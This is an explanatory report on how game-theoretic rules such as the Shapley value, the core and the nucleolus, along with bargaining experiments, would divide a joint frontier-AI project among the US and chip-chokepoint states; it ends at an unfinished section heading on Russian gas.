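# What share of a joint AI project could the countries that control essential chip inputs claim?

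## What would a joint AI project need from the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea?

In a joint AI project, several governments jointly build and own frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) and divide its profits, access and votes. So far this is mostly an idea. The London think tank Chatham House compares it with Airbus, which European partners set up to compete with the dominant aircraft makers, and calls the interest in such projects "aspirational but growing".

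Frontier AI runs on specialised chips, and nobody can make them at scale today without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. A chokepoint state is a country whose government can stop exports of an input that frontier AI chips need and that others cannot soon supply at scale. If one of these four countries joined a project, its negotiators could argue that the project is worth little without their country, and ask for a large part of the gains.

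Those gains would take several forms, some easier to divide than others. Profit is easy to split. Every member can have a copy of the trained model, and giving one to the Netherlands takes nothing from Japan except exclusivity. But running the model for millions of users takes processors, and each one placed in a Korean data centre is one fewer for Taiwan. A country with 10% of the votes may be unable to decide anything, but could block every decision if unanimity were required. Members might also gain security guarantees, which mainly the United States could offer and which Taiwan might value more than any dividend. Chatham House advises countries with a specialised strength to trade it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power, which suggests that it does not see money as the main gain. To describe a country's share as "30% of the project", as bargaining theory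 does, we have to assume that such a package can be given a single value. This is a strong simplification, but a share cannot be calculated without it.

### From a drawing in California to a finished processor

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, then send the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer.

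TSMC prints a chip's finest layers with EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The light bounces off a patterned plate called a mask and carries the pattern onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells machines that can do this. Much of the equipment and chemistry used alongside them is Japanese. Hoya and AGC are the main makers of mask blanks, the extremely flat plates with dozens of reflective layers from which masks are made. Before each exposure, a coating tool, nearly always from Tokyo Electron, spreads a liquid called photoresist over the wafer. Photoresist changes chemically where light strikes it, so the tool can then wash part of it away and leave the pattern behind. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical are among the leading photoresist suppliers. TSMC repeats the cycle for each layer, then cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies.

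A logic die, the part that does the calculating, can process data much faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, therefore stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor. TSMC joins the logic dies and the HBM on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, a packaging process it calls CoWoS, and mounts the assembly on a small circuit board. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, supplies almost all of the insulating film used in these boards.

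Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps as of July 2026. More recent figures for foundries and memory come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Japan's strength is spread across many small markets, so no single percentage covers it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* ranks Japan first in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery.

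| Step | Main companies | Latest share | Who licenses exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia | about 86%, one firm (Akimitsu) | US Commerce Department |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74%, three firms (Akimitsu) | mainly US Commerce Department |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% (Akimitsu) | Dutch foreign ministry |
| Foundry work, all generations | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce) | Taiwan's economics ministry |
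| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | about 90% (Akimitsu) | Taiwan's economics ministry |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung | 50% and 33% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | South Korea's trade ministry |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and three others | 90%, five firms (Akimitsu) | Japan's trade ministry for the first two |
| Photoresist, mask blanks, coating tools, packaging film | JSR, Hoya, AGC, Tokyo Electron, Ajinomoto | Japan leads (Elcano Royal Institute) | Japan's trade ministry |

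The last column simplifies the law. The United States also uses its foreign direct product rule to claim control over many goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a Korean or Dutch exporter may have to meet American requirements as well as those of its own government.

The TSMC figure covers all contract chipmaking, including older chips for cars and televisions. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, but that number comes from a 2021 report and is probably somewhat high now.

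For a bargain between governments, the country matters more than the company. Kwon (2026) reported in October, in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, that the investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in third-quarter HBM sales, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The change makes no difference to South Korea's position in such a bargain, because its trade ministry licenses the exports of both companies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Akimitsu uses, measures concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage market shares, and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Counterpoint's figures for HBM give an index of about 3,900 by company and about 7,200 by the country where the companies have their headquarters.

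Japan is the easiest of the four to overlook. Robyn Klingler-Vidra of King's College London, writing in Asia Times, ranks Taiwan first and South Korea second in Asia's AI industry, and credits Japan mainly with robotics. But Japan also supplies mask blanks, which few people outside the industry have heard of. A chip factory that ran out of them would soon be unable to print new designs.

### What is inside the Dutch machine

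The EUV machines that a joint project would need from the Netherlands are only partly Dutch. ASML's *Our business strategy* puts suppliers' share of the company's bill of materials at about 80%. An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, according to TrendForce, and the newest model costs more than $350 million.

The machine fires a powerful laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 60,000 times a second, and turns each droplet into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, including glass and air, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

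Three of these subsystems come from outside the Netherlands, or at least began there:

- The light source is American. It comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013 to speed up the development of EUV, as Silicon Canals recounts.
- The mirrors are German. ZEISS makes them, and its output sets a ceiling on ASML's, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* indicates. For the newest machines ZEISS works on individual mirrors for months.
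- The laser is German too. TRUMPF builds it in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. The latest version has more than 450,000 parts of its own and weighs over 20 tons, by the count in Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*, and TRUMPF scheduled the first deliveries to ASML for 2026.

The wider supplier base has a similar spread. ASML reported 5,100 suppliers for 2025. LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* places about 1,600 of them, fewer than a third, in the Netherlands, with roughly 1,450 in Asia, 1,350 in North America and 700 in the rest of Europe. It is a software vendor's blog post, so it is not the strongest evidence.

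The Dutch government can block exports of ASML's finished machines, but the US government can block exports of the light source, without which ASML can't finish them. ASML owns Cymer, which makes the light source, but this doesn't help the Dutch much because the American subsidiary still ships from the United States under US export law. The German government would find it harder to withhold mirrors and lasers, because EU law lets most such goods move freely between member states. But Germany's contribution is about as hard to do without in engineering terms as the Dutch one, so a German negotiator could make most of the same argument.

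The Netherlands also depends on ASML's customers. ASML's sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 came from chipmakers, and only a few companies want its EUV machines in large numbers: TSMC for logic, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for memory, with Intel some way behind. South Korea needs Dutch machines to make advanced memory, and the Netherlands needs South Korean and Taiwanese orders to keep ASML's factories busy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that the AI industry is better seen as a network than as a chain. No country in the industry is in the position of a chain's furthest upstream member, which depends on nobody.

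### Two countries and one project

Suppose only the United States and the Netherlands are negotiating. The United States brings chip designers, AI developers and data centres, while the Netherlands brings EUV machines. Together they could run a project worth 100, in whatever unit both sides accept, but neither could achieve anything alone. Their contributions are complements, meaning they are worth much more together than apart.

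Bargaining theorists describe such a situation by listing coalition values, which measure what each possible group of countries could achieve without the rest. In this example, the value is 0 for either the United States or the Netherlands alone and 100 for the two together. A veto player is a member without whom every coalition is worth nothing, so both countries are veto players.

The surplus is what the members gain together beyond what they would have had without an agreement. Here it is the full 100. The simplest benchmark gives each side what it would have had anyway plus half of the surplus, because either side can destroy all of the surplus by walking out. Each side therefore gets 50, regardless of the price of an EUV machine or the far larger sum that the United States would spend on data centres. But the Dutch cannot get more than half by pointing out that they are indispensable,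 because the Americans are indispensable too.

The result changes when a country has a fallback. The numbers below are invented, and the split follows the same rule throughout.

| What happens if talks fail | US has | Netherlands has | Surplus | US ends with | Netherlands ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can do anything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The US builds weaker AI with older tools | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
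| The same, and the Dutch find other buyers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Ordinary trade in machines and chips goes on | 80 | 15 | 5 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

In the second case, the United States can achieve something without the Netherlands, so the Netherlands is no longer a veto player and its share drops from 50 to 30. In the third case, having other buyers raises the Dutch share to 40, although the Netherlands contributes no more to the project than before.

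The fourth case is closest to how things stand in 2026. If talks about a joint project collapsed, ASML would presumably keep selling machines to TSMC, TSMC would keep making processors for Nvidia, and American companies would keep training models with them. The United States would still have most of what the project was supposed to deliver to it. The surplus is then only 5, and the agreement improves the Dutch position by 2.5.

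If talks fail, the countries outside the coalition could either stop supplying it or keep trading as usual. A coalition value assumes that they supply nothing, which amounts to an embargo. A Dutch minister who calls the project worthless without the Netherlands is assuming an embargo, while an American negotiator who dismisses this claim is assuming that trade continues. They may agree on every technical fact about EUV lithography and still be 30 percentage points apart on the Dutch share. Which of them is right depends on whether the Dutch government would really stop the exports, which is a political question.

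### Why a large market share is not a veto

Market shares show who sells an input today, but a seller's veto depends on what would happen if it stopped selling. That veto can be stronger or weaker than the seller's market share suggests.

TSMC's share of foundry revenue is twelve times Samsung's. But according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had products from the newest generation of chips, known as 2-nanometre, on sale in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Other companies can evidently make very advanced chips. TSMC's large share does not establish whether they could make enough AI processors, with few enough defects, to replace Taiwan's output.

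Whether a joint project would need South Korea's HBM depends on the project's size. If South Korea stopped all exports, the remaining supply would be Micron's 18% of the market plus whatever newcomers such as China's CXMT could add. CXMT aims to start production at the end of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026). The loss would be disastrous for the world's AI industry as a whole, but a single project that needed a tenth of the world's HBM could in principle buy it all from Micron, if it paid enough or the US government gave it priority. A project as large as today's whole industry could not do this. Nor could a project of any size replace ASML's new EUV machines, because no other company makes them.

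A large market share can also shrink once a government uses it as leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by fostering its own producers so it could do without the Japanese ones, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Japan's market share before the dispute would have been a poor guide to its bargaining power some years later.

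Akimitsu defends the use of market shares here. He accepts that a high share often means little, but argues that it indicates a bottleneck when the market consists of a single production step with "few or no ready substitutes". That seems right, but it depends largely on what "ready" means. An input could lack a ready substitute whether a rival would need eighteen months to supply it or fifteen years, and that difference matters a great deal for a project that would run for a decade or more.

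Cost is an even worse guide than market share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated what the designers of AI chips spent on components in the last quarter of 2025. Memory took 63%, packaging 15% and logic dies 13%. EUV machines are not on the list at all, because chipmakers pay for them and recover the money through the price of dies and memory. Akimitsu gives the formula that explains why this matters less than one might think. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

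θ = px / C,

and a 1% rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ percent. With θ at 0.13, a 10% rise in the price of logic dies adds 1.3% to the component cost of an AI chip, which Nvidia would hardly notice. If there were no logic dies, on the other hand, there would be no chip. The smaller θ is, the less a supplier's country can threaten by way of price, and the more its leverage rests on cutting off the supply altogether.

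This also means that a country can hold a veto over something very cheap, and that many countries may hold one. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. Not all of these are vetoes, for the reasons above, and many are in the same few countries. But each additional country that does hold a veto weakens the special claim of the Netherlands or Taiwan, because the project is worth nothing without that country either.

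## What share does the Shapley value give to a country with a veto?

Two countries can settle a negotiation by splitting the surplus equally. With five countries, some groups of two, three or four might achieve something on their own, and a rule for dividing the gains has to take all of these groups into account. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each country the average value it adds across all the orders in which the countries could join. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Here that means an estimate, made before the talks begin, of what the Netherlands' or Japan's position is worth.

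Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value* that when every country is essential, it is impossible to pay each one whatever the project would lose without it. If five countries were each indispensable to a project worth 100, each would be owed the full 100, and the payments would total 500.

### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the coalition value of a group S. A country i that joins the group adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In a project with n members, the Shapley value of i is

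φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of countries in S. The first bracket is a probability. If the countries arrive in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S are in the room when i walks in. The second bracket is what i's arrival adds.

Nobody thinks that countries really join projects in random order. Shapley started from properties that a reasonable division should have, now known as his axioms, and proved that only one rule has them all. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, list four:

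- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole project.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a project is a combination of two others, each member's share is the same combination of its shares in those two.

Shapley's own list had three, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because he folded efficiency and the null player into one.

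*The Shapley Value* (Narahari 2012) gives the full proof, which relies on a simple kind of project in which every member of one group is essential and nobody else matters. Outsiders get nothing, by the null player axiom, and the essential members split everything equally because they are interchangeable. Any project is a sum of these simple projects with positive or negative weights, so linearity fixes every share.

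### Five countries in 120 orders

In the five-country example, the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan divide a project worth 100. We assume for now that all five are indispensable, so any smaller group is worth 0.

Suppose they join in the order United States, Japan, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea. The first four add nothing, because four countries can achieve no more than one. When South Korea arrives the value jumps from 0 to 100, and the rule gives South Korea credit for all of it. This is obviously unfair to the others, but they get their turn. Five countries can line up in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each country comes last in 24 of them. Its average added value is therefore

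24/120 × 100 = 20.

The formula gives the same answer. South Korea adds value only if the other four countries have already joined, and the probability of that is 4! × 0! / 5! = 1/5.

As in the two-country case, a country's share does not depend on the price of its input, its population or its military strength. Costs matter only because the members recover their spending before dividing the remaining 100. If the United States spends forty times as much as the Netherlands, it gets forty times as much back, and then each of them receives 20. Controlling a second essential input does not increase a country's share either. Japan might be able to stop the project by withholding either mask blanks or coating tools, but it still comes last in only 24 orders.

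If there are s veto players and together they can achieve the full value without anybody else, each gets 1/s of the total and any other member gets nothing (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014, *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*). The five countries therefore have good reason to care whether another country gains a veto. Germany makes the mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines, and if it established itself as a sixth veto player, each of the original five would get 16.7 instead of 20, even though its own contribution would be the same.

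When one country loses its veto, the others' shares rise. If other countries learned to make the same chips as Taiwan in the same quantities, Taiwan would lose its veto entirely. Its share would drop from 20 to 0, and the other four would rise to 25. Béal and colleagues show that these gains and losses balance. If one of the five vetoes disappeared at random, each country would have a one-in-five chance of losing 20 and a four-in-five chance of gaining 5, for an average change of zero. But countries can influence whose veto disappears, and each gains if it is another country's. By this arithmetic, the Netherlands would gain from helping to build advanced chip factories outside Taiwan, and Taiwan would gain from a rival to ASML.

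### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council also has five members with a veto, and other members without one. In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik turned the Shapley value into an index of voting power. A group of members is worth 1 if it can pass a resolution and 0 if it cannot, so a member's share is the probability that its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one.

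The Council then had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. A temporary member made the difference only if it came seventh, after the five permanent members and one other temporary member. The chance of this is 1 in 462. The six temporary members together therefore had 1.3% of the power, and each permanent member had 19.7%.

The Security Council now has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes. A temporary member casts the deciding vote only if it comes ninth, after the five permanent members and three of the other nine temporary ones, which happens in about 0.19% of orders. Each permanent member still has 19.6%, so adding four seats without a veto barely reduced the veto holders' shares.

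A joint AI project could similarly admit a dozen countries that bring customers or engineers, and the founders' shares would barely change as long as the new members did not gain vetoes. If the founding treaty required unanimity for every important decision, each newcomer could block future agreements as effectively as the Netherlands could, even if it supplied nothing the project needed.

### What other rules would give

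The core is the set of divisions that no group of members could improve on by leaving. When all five countries are indispensable, any group that leaves gets 0, so every division of the 100 without negative shares is in the core. This includes 20 for each country, but also 96 for Taiwan and 1 for each of the others. It even includes 100 for the United States and nothing for the other four, because they would also get nothing if they left.

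A country with the only veto is in a very different position. Suppose a project worth 100 needs the Netherlands and either one of two interchangeable chipmaking countries. The only division in the core gives the Netherlands all 100. If one chipmaking country were getting 5, the Netherlands and the other could do the project without it and split that 5. The Shapley value gives the Netherlands 66.7 and each chipmaking country 16.7, because the Netherlands completes the project in four of the six orders in which the three countries could join, the four where it does not come first. Narahari works the same case with 300 to divide and finds 200, 50 and 50.

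A third rule, the nucleolus, always selects exactly one division. A group's excess is what its members would receive under a proposed division minus what the group could get on its own. The group with the smallest excess has the strongest reason to object. The nucleolus makes the smallest excess as large as possible and settles ties by comparing the next smallest. If five countries are all indispensable, the country with the smallest share has the smallest excess, so the nucleolus gives each country 20. With one veto player and two interchangeable partners, it gives the veto player everything, as the core does.

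For five veto players, the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give an equal split, although the first is based on average contributions and the second on complaints. An equal split is also the centre of the core. This makes 20 each a natural benchmark, but the core alone gives no reason to expect it.

Weighted Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom. Each country has a weight, and the members of an essential group divide the group's value in proportion to their weights. If the United States had a weight of 4 and the other countries 1 each, it would get 50 and they would get 12.5 each. The weights must be chosen outside the mathematics. An American negotiator would presumably propose basing them on economic size or military protection, and a Dutch one would reply that sovereign states are equal.

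### Procedures that lead to the Shapley value

Governments don't have to divide anything fairly, so economists have looked for negotiating procedures that would lead selfish bargainers to the Shapley value anyway. Lu and Stancsics name three such models, by Gul (1989), Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), and Stole and Zwiebel (1996).

In Gul's model, members meet in pairs at random, and one offers to buy the other's stake. A member who sells takes the money and leaves, while the buyer continues with both stakes. Under certain conditions, the members' average earnings approach their Shapley values as the time between meetings gets shorter.

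In Stole and Zwiebel's model, a firm bargains with its workers one at a time, and no contract is final. If one worker leaves, the firm has to renegotiate with all the others. Each deal gives the firm and the worker an equal gain compared with what they would have if that worker left. Here, the United States is the firm and the four chokepoint states are the workers. If Taiwan leaves, the project is worth nothing, so Taiwan and the United States both lose their entire shares. Since their gains from the deal must be equal, their shares must be equal too. The same holds for the other three states, so each of the five countries gets 20.

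The result depends on those deals staying open. Suppose instead that the United States pays the four countries in cash, one after another, and that each payment is final. By the time it reaches the fourth country, its earlier payments are already spent, so the last signature is worth the full 100 to the pair, who split it 50–50. The third country can foresee that only 50 will remain, so it gets 25. The second gets 12.5 and the first gets 6.25, which leaves 6.25 for the United States and means that every country would want to sign last. Property developers face the same problem, known as the holdout problem in land assembly, when they need a whole row of houses and one owner refuses to sell. One remedy is a treaty under which no country receives anything until all five have signed.

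The right to make proposals also affects the shares. In a widely used model by Baron and Ferejohn (1989), a member chosen at random proposes a division and the others vote on it. If they reject it, the value is multiplied by a factor δ, which is less than 1, and the process repeats. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), when all n members must agree, the proposer offers each of the others δ/n of the total and keeps the rest. With five countries and a loss of 5% per failed round, the proposer gets 24 out of 100 and each of the others gets 19. Since each country proposes a fifth of the time, the average is 20 again. But if the United States made half of the proposals and the other four split the rest equally, the United States would average 50 and the others 12.5 each, the same shares that the weights of 4 and 1 produced. Whoever drafts the treaty therefore has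 an advantage, even when every signatory can reject it.

### What happens if the talks fail

The shares of 20 depend on the embargo assumption, under which any group of fewer than five countries gets nothing. Suppose instead that ordinary chip trade continues if the talks fail, and that the United States alone would then keep 80 of the 100. The calculation can leave out the other four countries' ordinary export earnings, since they would earn that money with or without the project.

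Every group that contains the United States is now worth at least 80, and only the full group of five is worth 100. A chokepoint state adds nothing unless it is the last to join. If it is last, it raises the value from 80 to 100. This happens in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is

1/5 × 20 = 4.

The United States adds 100 when it joins last and 80 otherwise, which averages 84. Linearity gives the same result more directly. The project is the sum of 80 that the United States can achieve alone and 20 that requires all five, so only the 20 is divided.

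The same axiom also covers uncertainty. Narahari illustrates it with a cricket match, where a player's expected payoff before the toss is the average of the payoffs from winning and losing it. If p is the probability that failed talks would lead to an embargo, each chokepoint state gets 4 + 16p.

| Chance that failed talks lead to an embargo | United States | Each chokepoint state | The four together |
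|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| One in two | 52 | 12 | 48 |
| One in ten | 77.6 | 5.6 | 22.4 |
| None | 84 | 4 | 16 |

The Dutch share differs by a factor of five between the top and bottom rows, although ASML has the same monopoly in both. As long as everyone expects ordinary trade to continue, the bottom of the table is a better guide than the top. An embargo would also cost the four countries their export earnings. The table omits this loss, but an American negotiator would consider it because it affects whether anyone would believe the threat.

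More detailed bargaining models support the emphasis on what happens if talks fail. In *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) study negotiations that may break down after any failed round, leaving each player with its own fixed amount. Under a unanimity rule, a player's equilibrium payoff always rises with the amount it would get in a breakdown.

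### Students with vetoes

Experimenters can test some of this by giving people a veto over real money. Most of the experiments have one veto holder and two other players, and the veto holder needs only one of them. The veto holder's Shapley value is then two-thirds of the total, or slightly less if the third player adds something.

Models of self-interested bargaining often give the veto holder far more than that. Winter (1994) showed in *Voting And Vetoing* that players without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see in an experiment from *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009). Three students had up to 20 rounds to agree on how to divide 120 points. One "strong" player had three votes, the two "weak" players had two votes each, and a proposal needed five votes to pass. In each round, a computer randomly picked one player's proposal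 for a vote.

If the group reached round 20, the proposer could take all 120 points, because rejection would leave everyone with nothing. Each player could therefore expect 40 on average, so 40 points are enough to win a vote in round 19. The strong player needs one weak player's vote, so it keeps 80 when it proposes. It also gets 40 whenever a weak player proposes, because nothing can pass without it. Its average is (80 + 40 + 40)/3, or 53.3. A weak player gets 80 when it proposes, has an even chance of 40 when the strong player proposes, and gets nothing when the other weak player does, for an average of 33.3. In round 18, it therefore takes more points to win the strong player's vote and fewer to win a weak player's. Repeating this reasoning back to round 1 gives the strong player an expected 118 of the 120 points.

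Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested a similar three-person game in which the money shrank after every failed proposal. It shrank by 50% each time in one version and by 5% in the other, according to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*.

Lu and Stancsics dropped the formal procedure. They put students in Zurich in groups of three and gave each group five minutes to divide 100 points in an online chat. The two small players could earn nothing without the "big" player. The big player and one small player could earn 10, 30 or 90 between them, depending on the session, and all three could earn 100. Students who had done better at an earlier task were more likely to get the big role, so that it would seem at least partly deserved.

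The table below uses the 5% version for Kagel and colleagues and the sessions with 90 points for Lu and Stancsics.

| Experiment | Shapley value of the veto holder | Competing prediction | What the veto holder got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and colleagues | 66.7% | 92% as proposer, 80% otherwise | 62% as proposer, 52% otherwise |
| Drouvelis and colleagues | 66.7% | 98% in either role | 67% as proposer, 61% otherwise |
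| Lu and Stancsics | 63.3% | 90% (nucleolus) | 41% |

Veto holders got less than the models of selfish bargaining predicted in every case, and usually much less. The Shapley value was closer in the first two experiments, but those percentages cover only the games in which the veto holder and one partner split everything between them. In 28% of the Nottingham games, all three players received something. Inexperience probably explains some of the shortfall. In the last four of ten games, the veto holder's share in two-person deals rose to 70% when it made the proposal and 66% when it didn't.

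The Zurich result is harder to reconcile with either rule. When the big player and one partner could earn only 10 or 30 points without the third player, the big player averaged 34 and 35 points respectively, little more than an equal split. Raising the figure to 90 made the third player almost superfluous, but the big player's average rose by only about 6 points. Equal division was the most common outcome in every version. In other games, two players were essential and the third contributed nothing. Both the Shapley value and the nucleolus give the third player zero, but the students gave that player 20 points on average.

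Lu and Stancsics report that an earlier experiment by Murnighan and Roth (1977) produced results close to the Shapley value, much closer than their own. It had one monopolist and two interchangeable partners, and the second partner added nothing once the monopolist and the first had agreed. They add that the monopolist earned less when the players could communicate more, and offer this as one reason for their own lower figure, since their students could write whatever they liked. The other reason they give is that including everybody was often worth much more in their games, which made an equal three-way deal attractive.

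Communication sometimes helps the stronger side. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that when a proposer needs only a majority, the other players use private messages to undercut one another for a place in the deal, and the proposer ends up with more. When everyone must consent, players can't undercut one another. They then write mostly in public and mostly about fairness, and the divisions become more equal. Five countries that all hold vetoes would be in this second situation.

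If all five countries are indispensable and failed talks would mean an embargo, a preference for equality changes nothing, because the Shapley value is already an equal split. It could matter more if trade would continue after failed talks, where the Shapley value gives 84 to the United States and 4 to each of the others. The students' behaviour suggests each of those four might get somewhat more than 4. This is weak evidence about governments, because the Zurich students were dividing about 60 Swiss francs between strangers, and an American president would have to explain to Congress why the United States had given up something it could have kept.

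Strength can also put off potential partners. The economist Changxia Ke and co-authors studied games in which players first form a winning group and settle the division later. Players with too much power over the later division found it harder to attract partners. For this reason, partners could leave out a country whose input is very useful, but not one with a true veto.

### Renegotiation and delay

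A joint AI project would run for years, and its members would probably revisit their shares more than once. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies this kind of repeated bargaining with a single veto holder. In each round, a three-person committee divides 60 tokens. A new division needs the votes of the veto holder and one other member, and if it fails, the previous round's division applies again. In Nunnari's main equilibrium, the veto holder's share moves towards 100% over time, even if the shares start equal. The veto holder offers one of the other members a temporary gain at the third's expense, keeps part of what the third loses, and later does the same with the other two members' roles reversed.

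He tested this with 96 students in San Diego. After each round, the game continued with a probability of one-half in some sessions, to imitate impatient committees, and three-quarters in others, to imitate patient ones. The veto holder's average allocation rose from round to round in both, but more slowly in patient committees. Once the veto holder had at least two-thirds of the tokens, the division stayed in that range 97% or 98% of the time. The theory predicted that fairly equal divisions would disappear at once, but they survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, a later theoretical paper, offers a possible explanation: patient members without a veto can protect each other if both start with large shares.

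A veto holder can gain gradually in this way only if another member can be outvoted. If all five countries keep their vetoes, none of them has to accept a cut, so the first division would be very hard to change later. If Taiwan and South Korea lost their vetoes after some years while the Netherlands kept its own, the Dutch could start to gain at their expense. Nunnari finds that, in theory, barring a veto holder from making proposals would prevent this by keeping it at its original share.

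Vetoes also delay agreement. In the Nottingham experiment, 51% of the games with a veto ended in the first round, compared with 73% of those in which any two players could agree. The average game took 2.38 rounds with a veto and 1.4 without. Delay did not reduce the money those students were dividing. In one version of the experiment by Kagel and colleagues, each failed round destroyed 5% of the money. Drouvelis and colleagues report that games in that version lasted 1.95 rounds on average, so delay destroyed a little under 5% of the money. The same number of failures would have destroyed a large part of it in the 50% version, where the players without a veto were willing to accept less.

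The closest laboratory match to five indispensable countries is a committee in which every member has a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013) compared three-person committees under majority and unanimity rules, and those that needed unanimity took longer to agree. Their later experiment, also covered in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, found that when everyone had to consent, delays were as common with three members as with seven, so five countries might not be much slower than three. In Merkel and Vanberg (2020), every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end and leave each player with a fixed fallback payment. Groups that needed unanimity talked for longer and broke down more often, especially when the fallback payments were unequal. The AI project may face the same problems, because the United States could fall back on 80 and its partners on nothing extra.

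## How does the share fall when the input can be replaced?

In the five-country example, the project is worth 100 with all five inputs and nothing if any is missing. If a real project lost an input, its members would look for a substitute, such as an older machine or a slower kind of memory, and would usually save part of the project's value. The replacement factor, s, is the fraction of the value that survives when one input is replaced. If s is 0, the country that supplies the input is a veto player, and if s is 1, the project keeps its full value without that country. The calculations below assume, as before, that any country that stays out of the project also stops supplying its input.

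### One substitute or four

Suppose first that the members could replace the Dutch input but no other. All five countries together are worth 100, the four without the Netherlands are worth 100s, and every other group is worth 0 because it lacks something essential. The Netherlands therefore adds value only if it joins last, when it raises the total from 100s to 100. It comes last in a fifth of the orders, so its share of the total is

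(1 − s) / 5.

When s = 0.6, the share is 8 out of 100, compared with 20 for a veto player. The other four countries get 23 each.

Now suppose that only the United States is essential and that the members can replace the other four inputs independently, so each missing input multiplies the value by s. At s = 0.5, the project is worth 50 without the Netherlands and 25 without the Netherlands and Japan. The United States alone could run a project worth 6.25.

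Any group without the United States is worth 0, so the United States gets credit for everything that exists when it arrives. If k of the other four countries are already there, the project needs 4 − k substitutes and is worth 100 × s^(4−k). The United States is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or fifth. Its share is therefore the average of five terms:

(1 + s + s² + s³ + s⁴) / 5 = (1 − s⁵) / (5(1 − s)).

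The right-hand side is the standard short form for such a sum. The other four countries are interchangeable, so they divide the rest equally.

| s | Share of a country with the only replaceable input | US share if all four other inputs are replaceable | Share of each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 38.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 46.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
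| 0.9 | 2 | 81.9 | 4.5 |

At every s between 0 and 1, a country gets a larger share if its partners' inputs are replaceable too. For example, if a group can find a substitute for Taiwan, Dutch machines add value to it even without Taiwan, which they couldn't do if Taiwan were essential. The Netherlands does best when its own input is essential and its partners' inputs are replaceable. If it kept its veto while the other three inputs had an s of 0.5, it would get 30.6, as much as the United States, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would get 12.9 each.

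The independence assumption probably understates the damage from losing two countries at once. A factory built to replace Taiwan's would still need Dutch machines, so losing both Taiwan and the Netherlands could leave much less than s² of the value.

### Russian gas and the countries it crossed

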